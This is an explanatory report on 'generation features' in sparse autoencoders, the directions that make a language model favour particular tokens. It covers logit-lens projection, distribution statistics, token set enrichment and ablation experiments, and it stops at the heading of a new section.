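# Generation features in sparse autoencoders: directions that push a language model towards particular tokens

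## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and how it can change the next token

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the long vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them can be described in plain words. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a feature for Arabic script and another for DNA sequences in a very small language model.

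Such descriptions mostly come from the text on which a feature is active, so they can miss how the feature affects the text that comes next. Suppose a model has two features, a freezer detector and a freezer promoter. The detector is active wherever a text mentions a freezer. The promoter is active after "She put the ice cream back in the", before any mention of a freezer, and makes "freezer" a likely next word. For both features, the passages around the active positions would mention freezers. But if someone turned on each feature by hand in the middle of a story about sailing, the promoter should make the model write "freezer", while the detector may not.

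Real features come close to this pair. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) show a feature at layer 27 of Google's Gemma-2-9B model whose list of promoted tokens begins with "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a similar contrast with letters of the alphabet. Earlier work had linked some features to the first letter of the current token, and the paper found others that raise or lower the scores of large sets of possible next tokens that share a first letter. These latter features were frequently active only at the model's final layer.

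### Names for features that push the output

In this report, a generation feature is one whose activation makes particular tokens, or an easily described kind of text, more likely in the model's output. An input feature is one best described by the text that activates it. No paper seems to define "generation feature" as a technical term, but the literature has several other terms. Bricken and colleagues wrote of "action features". Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, called a feature that promotes a recognisable class of tokens, such as present-tense verbs, a "prediction feature". They had separate names for features that mainly suppress tokens and for features that split the vocabulary by capital letters and leading spaces. The most common name now is probably "output feature", which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*,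 trace to a 2024 paper by Paulo and colleagues.

Researchers also label features with instructions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses "say a capital" and "say Austin" for features that are active while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to replace some of the model's layers.

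These names differ slightly in meaning. Bricken and colleagues used "action" and "input" for two ways of looking at the same feature, and could apply both to every feature of their one-layer model. Arad and colleagues use "input" and "output" for two roles, and a feature rarely has both. The closest thing to a technical use of "generation" is a remark in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). The paper reports, as an anecdotal observation, that some features strongly affected a probe (a simple classifier that looks for a grammatical concept in the model's activations) without similarly affecting the text the model generated. It suggests that representing a concept and generating it may be different things.

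### From the residual stream to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and produces its output one token at a time. For each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token at that position. Each layer then reads the vector and adds something to it, in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a block called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write a layer as

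$$h_{\text{mid}} = h_{\text{pre}} + R_A(h_{\text{pre}}), \qquad h_{\text{post}} = h_{\text{mid}} + R_M(h_{\text{mid}}),$$

where $R_A$ and $R_M$ are the outputs of the two blocks. Because the blocks only ever add, a vector that enters the stream at layer 5 is still there at the end unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

After the last layer the model rescales the stream vector to a standard size, a step called the final normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding. This matrix has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit, and a token scores high when its column points the same way as the stream vector. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $y$ into probabilities:

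$$P(t) = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_u e^{y_u}}.$$

Only differences between logits matter in this formula, so a feature that raised every logit by 3 would leave the probabilities unchanged. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift each feature's effects on the logits so that the median token gets zero. A token with a positive value then gains relative to the median token.

### The encoder and the decoder

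A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $h$, often the residual stream after some layer, and computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, produces one number per feature, the feature's activation, which is zero or positive. The decoder, on the right, tries to rebuild $h$ from those numbers. Written feature by feature, the reconstruction is

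$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, its feature direction. An active feature contributes its direction, scaled by its activation, and an inactive one contributes nothing.

The dictionary has far more directions than the vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and into 131,072 in the largest. The reason for the extra directions is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. But with so many directions, countless different sums would rebuild the same vector equally well, and most of them would be useless for interpretation.

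Sparsity narrows the choice because training favours or forces solutions in which nearly all activations are zero, so a handful of directions has to account for each vector. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Newer designs build sparsity into the function $\sigma$. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes JumpReLU as setting an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature, and TopK as keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

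The reconstruction is never exact. In Bricken and colleagues' main run, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction kept 79 percent of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions. Any experiment that only changes features cannot change what is in the remainder, $h - \hat{h}$, and *Language Defaults Before Content* notes this limit on its own results.

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, without reference to the next token, so its loss does not depend on whether the rest of the model uses a given direction. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues that autoencoders are organised around the most common short sequences of tokens in the input. Bricken and colleagues argue that, because training ignores downstream effects, a feature with a sensible effect on the output must reflect something about how the model works. For the same reason, a feature can respond to inputs that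 are easy to describe and still have no clear effect on the output.

### Reading and writing

Each feature therefore has two vectors. The dot product of its encoder vector, $k_i$, with the residual stream determines when the feature is active. When active, the feature adds its decoder vector, $v_i$, to the stream. Liu and Deng treat a feature as the pair of an encoder that "reads from" the stream and a decoder that "writes into" it, and they stress that either may be interpretable without the other. Lee and colleagues call the two vectors keys and values. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls the encoder "discriminative/detective" and the decoder "generative".

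The decoder literally writes to the stream only when a researcher edits an activation. In an ordinary run, the language model operates without the autoencoder, and the decoder vector $v_i$ describes a component that the stream already contains.

A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ because the best vector for detecting a direction may not be that direction itself. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with a freezer direction at (1, 0) and a kitchen direction at (0.6, 0.8). An encoder vector identical to the freezer direction would give 0.6 on a text that is purely about kitchens, which is a false alarm. The vector (1, −0.75) is a better detector because it gives 1 on the freezer direction and exactly 0 on the kitchen direction. Its cosine with the freezer direction, which the decoder adds, is only 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical direction. *Steering LLMs?* notes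 more generally that detection weights may reflect more than the signal of interest, and therefore takes the decoder vectors as the features.

The text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes can be quite different, even when the two vectors lie close together. For the Arabic script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, the text and the tokens match. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and the tokens it promoted most were Arabic characters or parts of them. Another of their features is most active on the word "the" in mathematical prose. Someone who knew only the activating token would call it a feature for "the", but it promotes words like "denominator".

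In a third case, the tokens a feature promotes are almost the opposite of those it is active on. The feature is active on single digits inside base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. It promotes base64 tokens but gives digits much lower weights than related features do. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, which would have combined two digits in a row into one token, so a lone digit is evidence that the next token is not a digit.

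### What an active feature adds to a logit

The effect on the output starts from a number called the logit weight. For feature $i$ and token $t$ it is the dot product of the feature direction $v_i$ with the token's column of the unembedding. If the feature has activation $a_i$, it adds $a_i$ times the logit weight to the token's logit. (Sorting the vocabulary by these weights produces token lists like the "freezer" list above.)

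If the freezer promoter has a logit weight of 0.5 on "freezer" and is active at strength 10, it adds 5 to that token's logit. Because the softmax is exponential, this multiplies the token's odds by $e^5$, about 148. If "freezer" had a probability of 0.001, its odds of 1 to 999 would rise to about 148 to 999, a probability of about 0.13. This assumes that the other logits don't change and ignores the final normalisation.

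Doubling the activation to 20 raises its contribution to the logit from 5 to 10. This squares the odds multiplier, from $e^5$ to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

| Activation | Added to the logit | Odds multiplied by | Probability of "freezer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.96 |

So a feature can look inert at the strengths it usually reaches and take over the output at twice or four times as much.

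The effect also depends on the token's starting probability. Adding the same 5 to the logit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.993, but it raises a probability of one in a million only to roughly one in 7,000, which nobody reading the output would notice. Bricken and colleagues give this as one way logit weights could overstate what a feature does, since the feature may be active only where other features have already made its tokens extremely unlikely. The logit weights on competing tokens matter too. If the promoter also had a logit weight of 0.4 on "fridge", then at activation 10 the probability of "freezer" relative to "fridge" would rise only by a factor of $e^1$, or about 2.7.

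Ignoring the final normalisation causes little error when a feature's addition to the stream is small. If the stream vector has length 100 and the feature adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the total length grows by half a percent, so the rescaling barely changes. If the added vector has length 100, the total length grows by 41 percent. The normalisation then shrinks everything by 29 percent, including the feature's own contribution, and all the logits change. The simple arithmetic is therefore least reliable for the large activations that researchers set by hand.

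### Direct effects, indirect effects and interventions

The arithmetic so far describes a feature's direct effect, which is how its direction changes the logits through the unembedding alone. Its indirect effect is the change in the output that comes through later layers, which also read the residual stream. In the Dallas example from Lindsey and colleagues, features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital" features, which in turn promote "say Austin" features, so much of the early features' effect on the answer passes through other features.

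Lee and colleagues put both effects into one formula. For a feature at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, a small increase in its activation changes the logits $y$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = U^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(I + J_M^k\right)\left(I + J_A^k\right)\right] v_i.$$

$U$ is the unembedding. The matrices $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ describe how the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer $k$ change when their input changes slightly. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged. Multiplying out the product gives a sum with one term for every route through the remaining layers. The term that contains only identities is the direct effect, $U^{\top} v_i$. If ten layers remain, the product has twenty factors and the sum has about a million terms, all but one of them indirect. Most of the indirect terms may be tiny, but we can't tell from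 the formula how large their sum is. A feature in the residual stream after the last layer has only a direct effect.

To find out what a feature does in an actual run, researchers change its activation and watch the output. Amplification means setting the activation higher than the input would make it. Bricken and colleagues "pinned" the Arabic script feature to the highest value they had observed, gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 as a prompt, and sampled the continuation; they report that text generated in this way matched their interpretation of the features. Arad and colleagues instead add a multiple of the largest activation that any feature has on the prompt:

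$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s \cdot a_{\max},$$

where $s$ is the steering factor. In their procedure the decoder's output then takes the place of the original stream vector. The edit therefore also throws away whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, which is a change of its own and has nothing to do with the feature.

To ablate an active feature, researchers set its activation to zero and measure what changes. Liu and Deng describe this as subtracting the feature's scaled direction from the stream once and changing nothing else. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic script feature on a short Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. Unlike amplification, ablation only works on text where the feature is active. Measuring either intervention at the output captures direct and indirect effects together.

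Comparing interventions also takes some measure of how hard each one pushes. A common choice is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, which states how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

$P$ is the next-token distribution after the intervention, and $Q$ is the one before. The KL divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they become more different. In the freezer example, it is about 0.51 at activation 10 and about 6.4 at activation 20, so doubling the activation increases it more than twelvefold. Two interventions matched by activation strength can therefore change the distribution by very different amounts, and matching them by KL divergence avoids this.

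Tied embeddings make a feature's logit weights harder to interpret. A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score possible output tokens. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices. When the matrix is shared, a direction that resembles the embedding of "freezer" automatically gets a high logit weight on "freezer". Judging by its logit weights, a feature that detects "freezer" can then seem to promote the word, because the residual stream still carries a trace of the word the model has just read.

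## Defining a generation feature by the tokens its direction points to

The simplest definition of a generation feature uses only its logit weights. A researcher multiplies the feature direction by the unembedding to get these weights, sorts the vocabulary by them and reads the top of the list. Researchers call this vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. If the top tokens form a recognisable group, such as words for cold things or verbs ending in "-ing", the feature counts as a generation feature for that group.

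### One matrix product

The whole calculation for feature $i$ is

$$\ell_i = U^{\top} v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the feature direction, $U$ is the unembedding, and $\ell_i$ holds one logit weight for each token. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one feature takes about 39 million multiplications. The model does the same amount of work in its last step every time it predicts a token. Projecting 25,000 features therefore costs as much as that last step costs on a text of 25,000 tokens, perhaps sixty pages.

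Describing a feature by its activating text takes much more work than projecting it onto the vocabulary. Someone has to run the model over a large corpus, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and have a person or another language model summarise them. The summary also depends on the corpus, so a feature for Arabic script would look dead in a corpus of English novels. Vocabulary projection uses no corpus, so two people with the same weights get the same list of tokens, and a feature that is active once in a billion tokens is tested in the same way as one that is active in every sentence. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give this independence from data as a reason to study weights, since particular inputs or data distributions can introduce biases.

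A second argument concerns cause and effect. Liu and Deng object that even an accurate description drawn from activating text cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when the feature is turned on or off. The logit weights describe part of that computation, because the model uses the unembedding to score tokens, and whatever part of a feature's direction remains at the last layer passes through it. The autoencoder's training ignores the model's output, so it cannot explain why ten words for cold things top the list.

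The formula above leaves out the final normalisation. Liu and Deng put it in:

$$\ell_i = U^{\top} N(v_i), \qquad N(v) = g \odot \frac{v}{\mathrm{rms}(v)}.$$

The expression for $N$ is the one for Gemma 2. Here $\mathrm{rms}(v)$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries, and $g$ is a list of learned multipliers, one for each dimension. Dividing by $\mathrm{rms}(v)$ rescales all of a feature's logit weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order, but the multipliers can. Suppose a stream has two dimensions, the feature direction is (1, 1), and the unembedding columns of two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Without the normalisation, the tokens' logit weights are 1 and 1.5, so the second token ranks higher. Multipliers of 2 and 0.5 change the weights to 2 and 0.75, which puts the first token ahead.

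Neither version reproduces exactly what happens in a run, because the model normalises the whole stream vector and not each feature separately. Liu and Deng acknowledge this as a modelling choice. Gemma 2 also passes its final logits through a "softcap", a function that squeezes them into a bounded range, which preserves their order but not their size. For this reason, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses logit weights only to describe the shape of a feature's effect, and does not compare the weights' absolute size between model families.

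### From neurons to features

Researchers first applied the idea to the neurons in a model's MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP, which they call a feed-forward layer, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines how active it is on the input $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream. In the paper's experiments, the function $f$ replaced negative numbers with zero. A sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder vectors have the same structure. The paper multiplied each value vector by the model's output embedding and turned the result into a probability distribution over tokens. The probabilities mean little, because the neuron's activation scales the value vector, but the order of the tokens is the same at every positive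 activation.

To test whether the order was meaningful, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and found the passage that most activated each neuron. They then checked whether the next token in that passage was also the top token of the neuron's value vector. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5 percent. That is thousands of times the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, though the top token was still wrong for more than 96 percent of neurons. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may not represent tokens in the same space as the output embedding, and they call their own assumption of a shared space naive.

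The rate was higher for neurons whose distributions were concentrated on one token. Geva and colleagues picked the 100 value vectors with the highest top probability, 97 of which came from layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the neuron's fifty most activating passages continued with the predicted token. One value vector had "part" as its top token, and 46 of its fifty passages continued with "part", for example after "in large". Later statistical work on features also looks for concentrated token lists.

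In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used a looser criterion than an exact match. They gave graduate students the top thirty tokens of each value vector and asked them to find patterns covering at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" near the top. The students assigned 37 percent of the top tokens to some concept across 120 vectors from GPT-2, and 55 percent in a model trained on Wikipedia.

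The students also did the exercise with random vectors, and found concepts for 16 percent of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 23 percent in the other model. People who look for patterns in thirty tokens will find some in noise. Concepts related to meaning covered 25 percent of the tokens for real GPT-2 vectors and 4 percent for random ones, a ratio of about six to one, compared with just over two to one for concepts of all kinds. But the students had no context and often saw fragments of words, so according to the paper, its figures for real vectors are too low.

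Geva and colleagues also split a neuron's effect on a token into two factors. The first is the dot product of the neuron's value vector with the token's embedding, called the static score because it does not depend on the input. The second is the dynamic coefficient, which is the neuron's activation on a given input. For a sparse autoencoder feature, these correspond to the logit weight and the activation. Vocabulary projection gives only the logit weight, so it can identify which tokens a feature would promote, but not when or how strongly.

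Bricken and colleagues brought the method to features in 2023. Their features were combinations of MLP neurons, so they first had to carry each direction into the residual stream:

$$\ell_i = v_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}.$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ holds the MLP's output weights. The next two matrices approximate the final normalisation. $\pi$ subtracts the mean and $L$ rescales each dimension. For the Arabic script feature, the histogram of logit weights had a large peak at zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The smaller peak appeared to consist of Arabic characters and pieces of them. Two of the pieces were the bytes \xd8 and \xd9, which begin the computer encoding of many Arabic characters but would look like junk to a reader who did not know this.

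Bricken and colleagues then trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point, and found a matching feature. The two features were active on nearly the same text, with a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights agreed less well. Arabic tokens had the largest weights for both features, while the weights in the large central peak were mostly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues hypothesize that this is due to interference, meaning that the model might ideally set all the central weights to zero but cannot because the features share too few dimensions. If this is right, nearly all the information in a list of logit weights is at its extreme end, and a small positive weight on a token is uninformative.

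Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights could overstate a feature's effect. Other features could already have ruled out the feature's tokens, the weights could be so small that even a strong activation barely matters, or the approximation of the normalisation could be poor. They do not think any of these happens in practice, because ablating the Arabic feature and pinning it at a high value both gave results that agreed with its logit weights. But their model had a single layer, with only fixed matrices and the normalisation between the features and the logits, so the result may not hold in deeper models.

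In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) introduced statistics for neurons that later work applied to features. They sorted neurons by how their logit weights are distributed across the whole vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. One such neuron raised the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a coherent set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of one part of the vocabulary, such as tokens that begin with a space, and lowers the rest.

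These neurons appeared at very similar depths in five GPT-2 medium models with different random starting points. Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the halfway point, then suppression neurons abruptly became predominant at the very end. Because GPT-2's tied embeddings could have produced this pattern artificially, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models and got largely the same result. They concluded that late layers build predictions by suppressing concepts as well as promoting them, whereas the 2022 paper had emphasised promotion.

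The suppression neurons also show that logit weights are a poor guide to when a neuron is active. These neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Someone who looked only at the text where a year-suppressing neuron is active would probably describe it as predicting years, although it makes them less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

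### The shape of a feature's logit weights

Bloom and Lin applied these statistics to sparse autoencoder features in 2024. They had trained autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and published more than 300,000 features. For this analysis they used layer 8, which they say they chose for no particular reason. Most features in that layer had logit weights that roughly followed a bell curve, with a few outliers that often belonged to related words. The positive outliers of feature 6649 were for words about statistics, but its negative outliers made no sense, as was typical.

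Three numbers describe how a list departs from the bell curve. Write $w_t$ for the feature's logit weight on token $t$, $\mu$ for the average over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, which measures the spread. Then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t\left(\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t\left(\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

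Skewness is positive if the long tail is on the right, where the promoted tokens are, and negative if it is on the left. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and grows when a few tokens lie very far from the average, because their distances are raised to the fourth power and dominate the sum. Some invented lists of 50,000 logit weights show how the three numbers behave. Each starts as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

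| Change to the bell curve | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 tokens moved up by 10 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 11.2 |
| 50 tokens moved down by 10 | 1.05 | −0.86 | 11.2 |
| 2,500 tokens moved up by 4 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 5.8 |
| Half the tokens moved up by 2, half down by 2 | 2.24 | 0 | 1.7 |

A feature that strongly promotes a few tokens has very high kurtosis and an ordinary spread. Skewness is the better sign of a feature that moderately promotes a large class of tokens. A feature that divides the whole vocabulary has a large spread and low kurtosis.

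Bloom and Lin found features of all these kinds. The outliers with very high kurtosis and low spread mostly promoted closing brackets or closing quotation marks. The prediction features had high positive skewness and a moderate standard deviation, between 0.03 and 0.07, and promoted digits, words in capitals or verbs of a particular form. The partition features had the largest spread, and the clearest of them had two peaks. Bloom and Lin were surprised that the peaks corresponded to whether a token starts with a space and whether it starts with a capital letter.

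The suppression features had low kurtosis and negative skewness, whereas Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons had high kurtosis. This makes the features look more like lopsided partition features. Bloom and Lin weren't sure that there is a clear boundary between suppression and partition features.

They also didn't give thresholds or say what proportion of features belongs to each class. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) had to stipulate thresholds for neurons. It set the number of partition neurons at 1,000, which fixed the cut-off for variance. It then set the kurtosis cut-off at about 231 above the kurtosis of a bell curve, high enough that no neuron fell into two classes. Cut-offs like these pick out clear cases, but we can't use them to find out how many generation features a model has, because the number depends on the cut-off.

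Avrahamy and colleagues provide better evidence that high kurtosis is meaningful. They compared random neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had identified as representing one concept each. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. In another model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, mainly in the middle and final layers. The model therefore learns this concentration, and it isn't simply a by-product of multiplying by the unembedding.

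Avrahamy and colleagues then used kurtosis to decompose neurons. Their method, ROTATE, turns a neuron's weight vector towards nearby directions whose token lists are more concentrated, and repeats this to collect several directions per neuron. They removed one of these directions from the neuron's output vector and had the model decode the remainder into tokens. The tokens associated with the removed direction appeared 87 to 90 percent less often. When they removed a different direction from the same neuron instead, those tokens appeared somewhat more often. ROTATE also gave better descriptions of what activates a neuron than existing sparse autoencoders did, although those autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons.

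High kurtosis can also come from tokens that almost never occurred in training. Every large vocabulary contains some, and their unembedding columns can be extreme. ROTATE drifted towards directions that point at these "glitch tokens", so Avrahamy and colleagues masked them. Bricken and colleagues likewise left very rare tokens out of their histograms. A feature with a single glitch token at the top of its list could have a very high kurtosis without promoting any token that a reader would ever see.

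*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* instead measures concentration as the share of the total absolute logit weight that comes from the $k$ largest absolute values. Measures of concentration don't depend on which tokens a feature promotes, so a feature that promotes twenty unrelated tokens can score as high as one that promotes twenty colours.

### Token set enrichment

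People usually identify the tokens a feature promotes by looking at the top ten or so, which can mislead when the feature promotes thousands. Bloom and Lin adapted a test that biologists use to check whether a known set of genes is unusually active in, for example, the tissue of patients with a disease. Their version, token set enrichment analysis, checks whether a feature promotes a known set of tokens unusually strongly.

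The method starts with a library of token sets, each a hypothesis about which tokens a feature might promote. Bloom and Lin built some sets from spelling rules: 33,135 tokens that start with a space, 16,777 that start with a capital letter, 2,775 entirely in capitals, 1,691 made of digits and 529 punctuation marks. They used an automatic part-of-speech tagger to build sets of verbs, including one of 216 past-tense verbs. Two more sets held the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls.

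The next step is to sort the vocabulary by the feature's logit weights and go down the list keeping a running total, which rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. In the simplest version of the biological test, the step sizes make the total end at zero, and the score is the total's greatest distance from zero. For example, suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the set contains two of them, ranked first and third. Each token in the set adds 1/2 and each other token subtracts 1/8. The total runs 0.5, 0.375, 0.875 and then falls to zero, so the score is 0.875, close to the maximum of 1. If the set were scattered evenly through the list, the total would stay near zero.

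Bloom and Lin repeated this for every set and the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, plotted the scores and looked for outliers. For each promising feature, they drew one histogram of logit weights for tokens inside the set and another for the rest, to see whether the two histograms separated.

Judging by its top tokens, feature 89 seemed to promote tokens made of a space and two capital letters. The enrichment score instead pointed to the whole set of tokens in capitals, and the histograms showed that the feature promoted many of them, not just the two-letter ones. The activating text supported this broader reading, since the feature also seemed to improve the model's predictions before longer words in capitals.

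Feature 5382 had the highest score, for verbs ending in "-ing". It promoted every token in that set except " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had wrongly included. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but the two scores were largely the same evidence, because many English verbs have one form for both.

The test can mislead, as with feature 2896. The feature scored highly for boys' names and not for girls' names, but Bloom and Lin conclude that it has to do with gender and is not a name-promoting feature. The 300 boys' names in the set were not among the tokens it promoted most. The tokens it raised outside that set included titles such as "Mr" and less common boys' names, and the ten tokens it lowered most were strongly associated with women. The feature was often active on punctuation after a word like "he" or "his". The test could only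 match the feature to sets in its library, which had none for "things to do with men". The shape statistics would not have revealed that the feature lowers words about women either, because its skewness was not negative.

A feature from the other side of the comparison, 18206, promoted girls' names, including ones outside the list of 300, such as " Nicole" and " Louise". But it was most active on the second half of girls' names that the tokenizer had split, such as the "ole" in "Carole". There is no obvious reason for the model to output another girl's name right after one. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the feature's list may contain girls' names only because the feature responds to them in the input. Bloom and Lin leave the question open and warn against taking enrichment results at face value in a model with tied embeddings.

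They state several other limits. The analysis covers only a feature's direct effect, and they had not studied other layers or models in detail. They also skipped the step in which biologists estimate how many high scores would arise by chance. This step matters because 5,000 features and five sets give 25,000 scores, so a threshold that a random list passes once in a thousand times would still produce 25 false hits.

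The limit they call the key one is that someone has to think of the sets in advance. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) may offer a way round this. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding itself, with one vector $w_t$ per token in place of activations:

$$w_t \approx \mu + \sum_j z_{t,j}\, d_j.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average token vector, and the $d_j$ are directions that many tokens share, with each token using only a few of them. The same decomposition could split a feature's logit weight on a token into contributions from these shared directions. If all the "-ing" verbs shared a direction, a feature that promotes those verbs would have a large dot product with that direction, and nobody would need to list the verbs first. However, the method learns its groups from how the model scores tokens, so a person still has to work out what the tokens in each group have in common. The fit is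 also approximate, and small errors of equal size in two token vectors can cause very different errors in their logits.

### First letters, and features that name no token

Some features have a clear effect on the output without promoting anything one would call a concept. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Features this common are hard to describe from their activating text, and many researchers had suspected that they were training artifacts. Vocabulary projection showed that one group of them raises or lowers tokens that begin with a particular letter. To find this group, the paper took the 100 tokens that each feature raised most and the 100 it lowered most, and kept the features for which at least 90 percent of either hundred began with the same letter.

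At layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, the model's last layer, 114 features passed. One of them affects tokens that start with "r" and is active on 16 percent of text. Another affects only tokens that start with "br" and is active on 0.6 percent. Twenty-one of the 114 were active on more than a tenth of tokens, and they made up a fifth of all features at that layer that were active that often. Describing the text they are active on would probably not have uncovered them, because many kinds of text can come before a word that starts with "r".

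The same paper also reports features that strongly affect the output but whose vocabulary projections are uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues had already found a similar neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its output vector was one of the longest in the model, yet its logit weights varied less than those of any other neuron. A neuron in the last layer can only act on the logits, and this one does so through the final normalisation. It makes the stream vector longer, the normalisation scales the whole vector down to compensate, and the differences between the logits shrink.

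Suppose the two leading tokens have logits that differ by 2, which gives them probabilities of 88 and 12 percent if the other tokens have negligible probability. If the neuron adds a vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the normalisation shrinks the logits by 29 percent. The difference falls to 1.41 and the probabilities become 80 and 20 percent. The tokens keep their order, but the probability is spread more evenly between them. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at high values, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures this evenness, generally rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. In some cases a higher activation lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

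*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* looked for features of this type by finding the ten directions in the residual stream to which the unembedding responds least. At layer 25, the paper's measure of overlap between a feature's encoder vector and these directions was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of features. But three quarters of the remaining features were active on more than a tenth of tokens, and these made up 40 percent of all features active that often. The tokens at the top of their lists were typically rare ones that the model had barely seen in training, and the paper calls them uninterpretable.

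Removing some of these directions from the stream changed the entropy of the output much more than removing the directions of random features. Two of the features point in nearly opposite directions, and their combined activation closely followed the model's entropy. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy. This effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the scaling of the final normalisation fixed, as one would expect if the features work by changing the length of the stream vector. Other features in the same directions had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers can only guess at what they do. A feature like those in the pair makes some tokens more likely by making the model less confident, but which tokens depends on what the model was about to write.

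## Defining a generation feature by what changes when it is switched on

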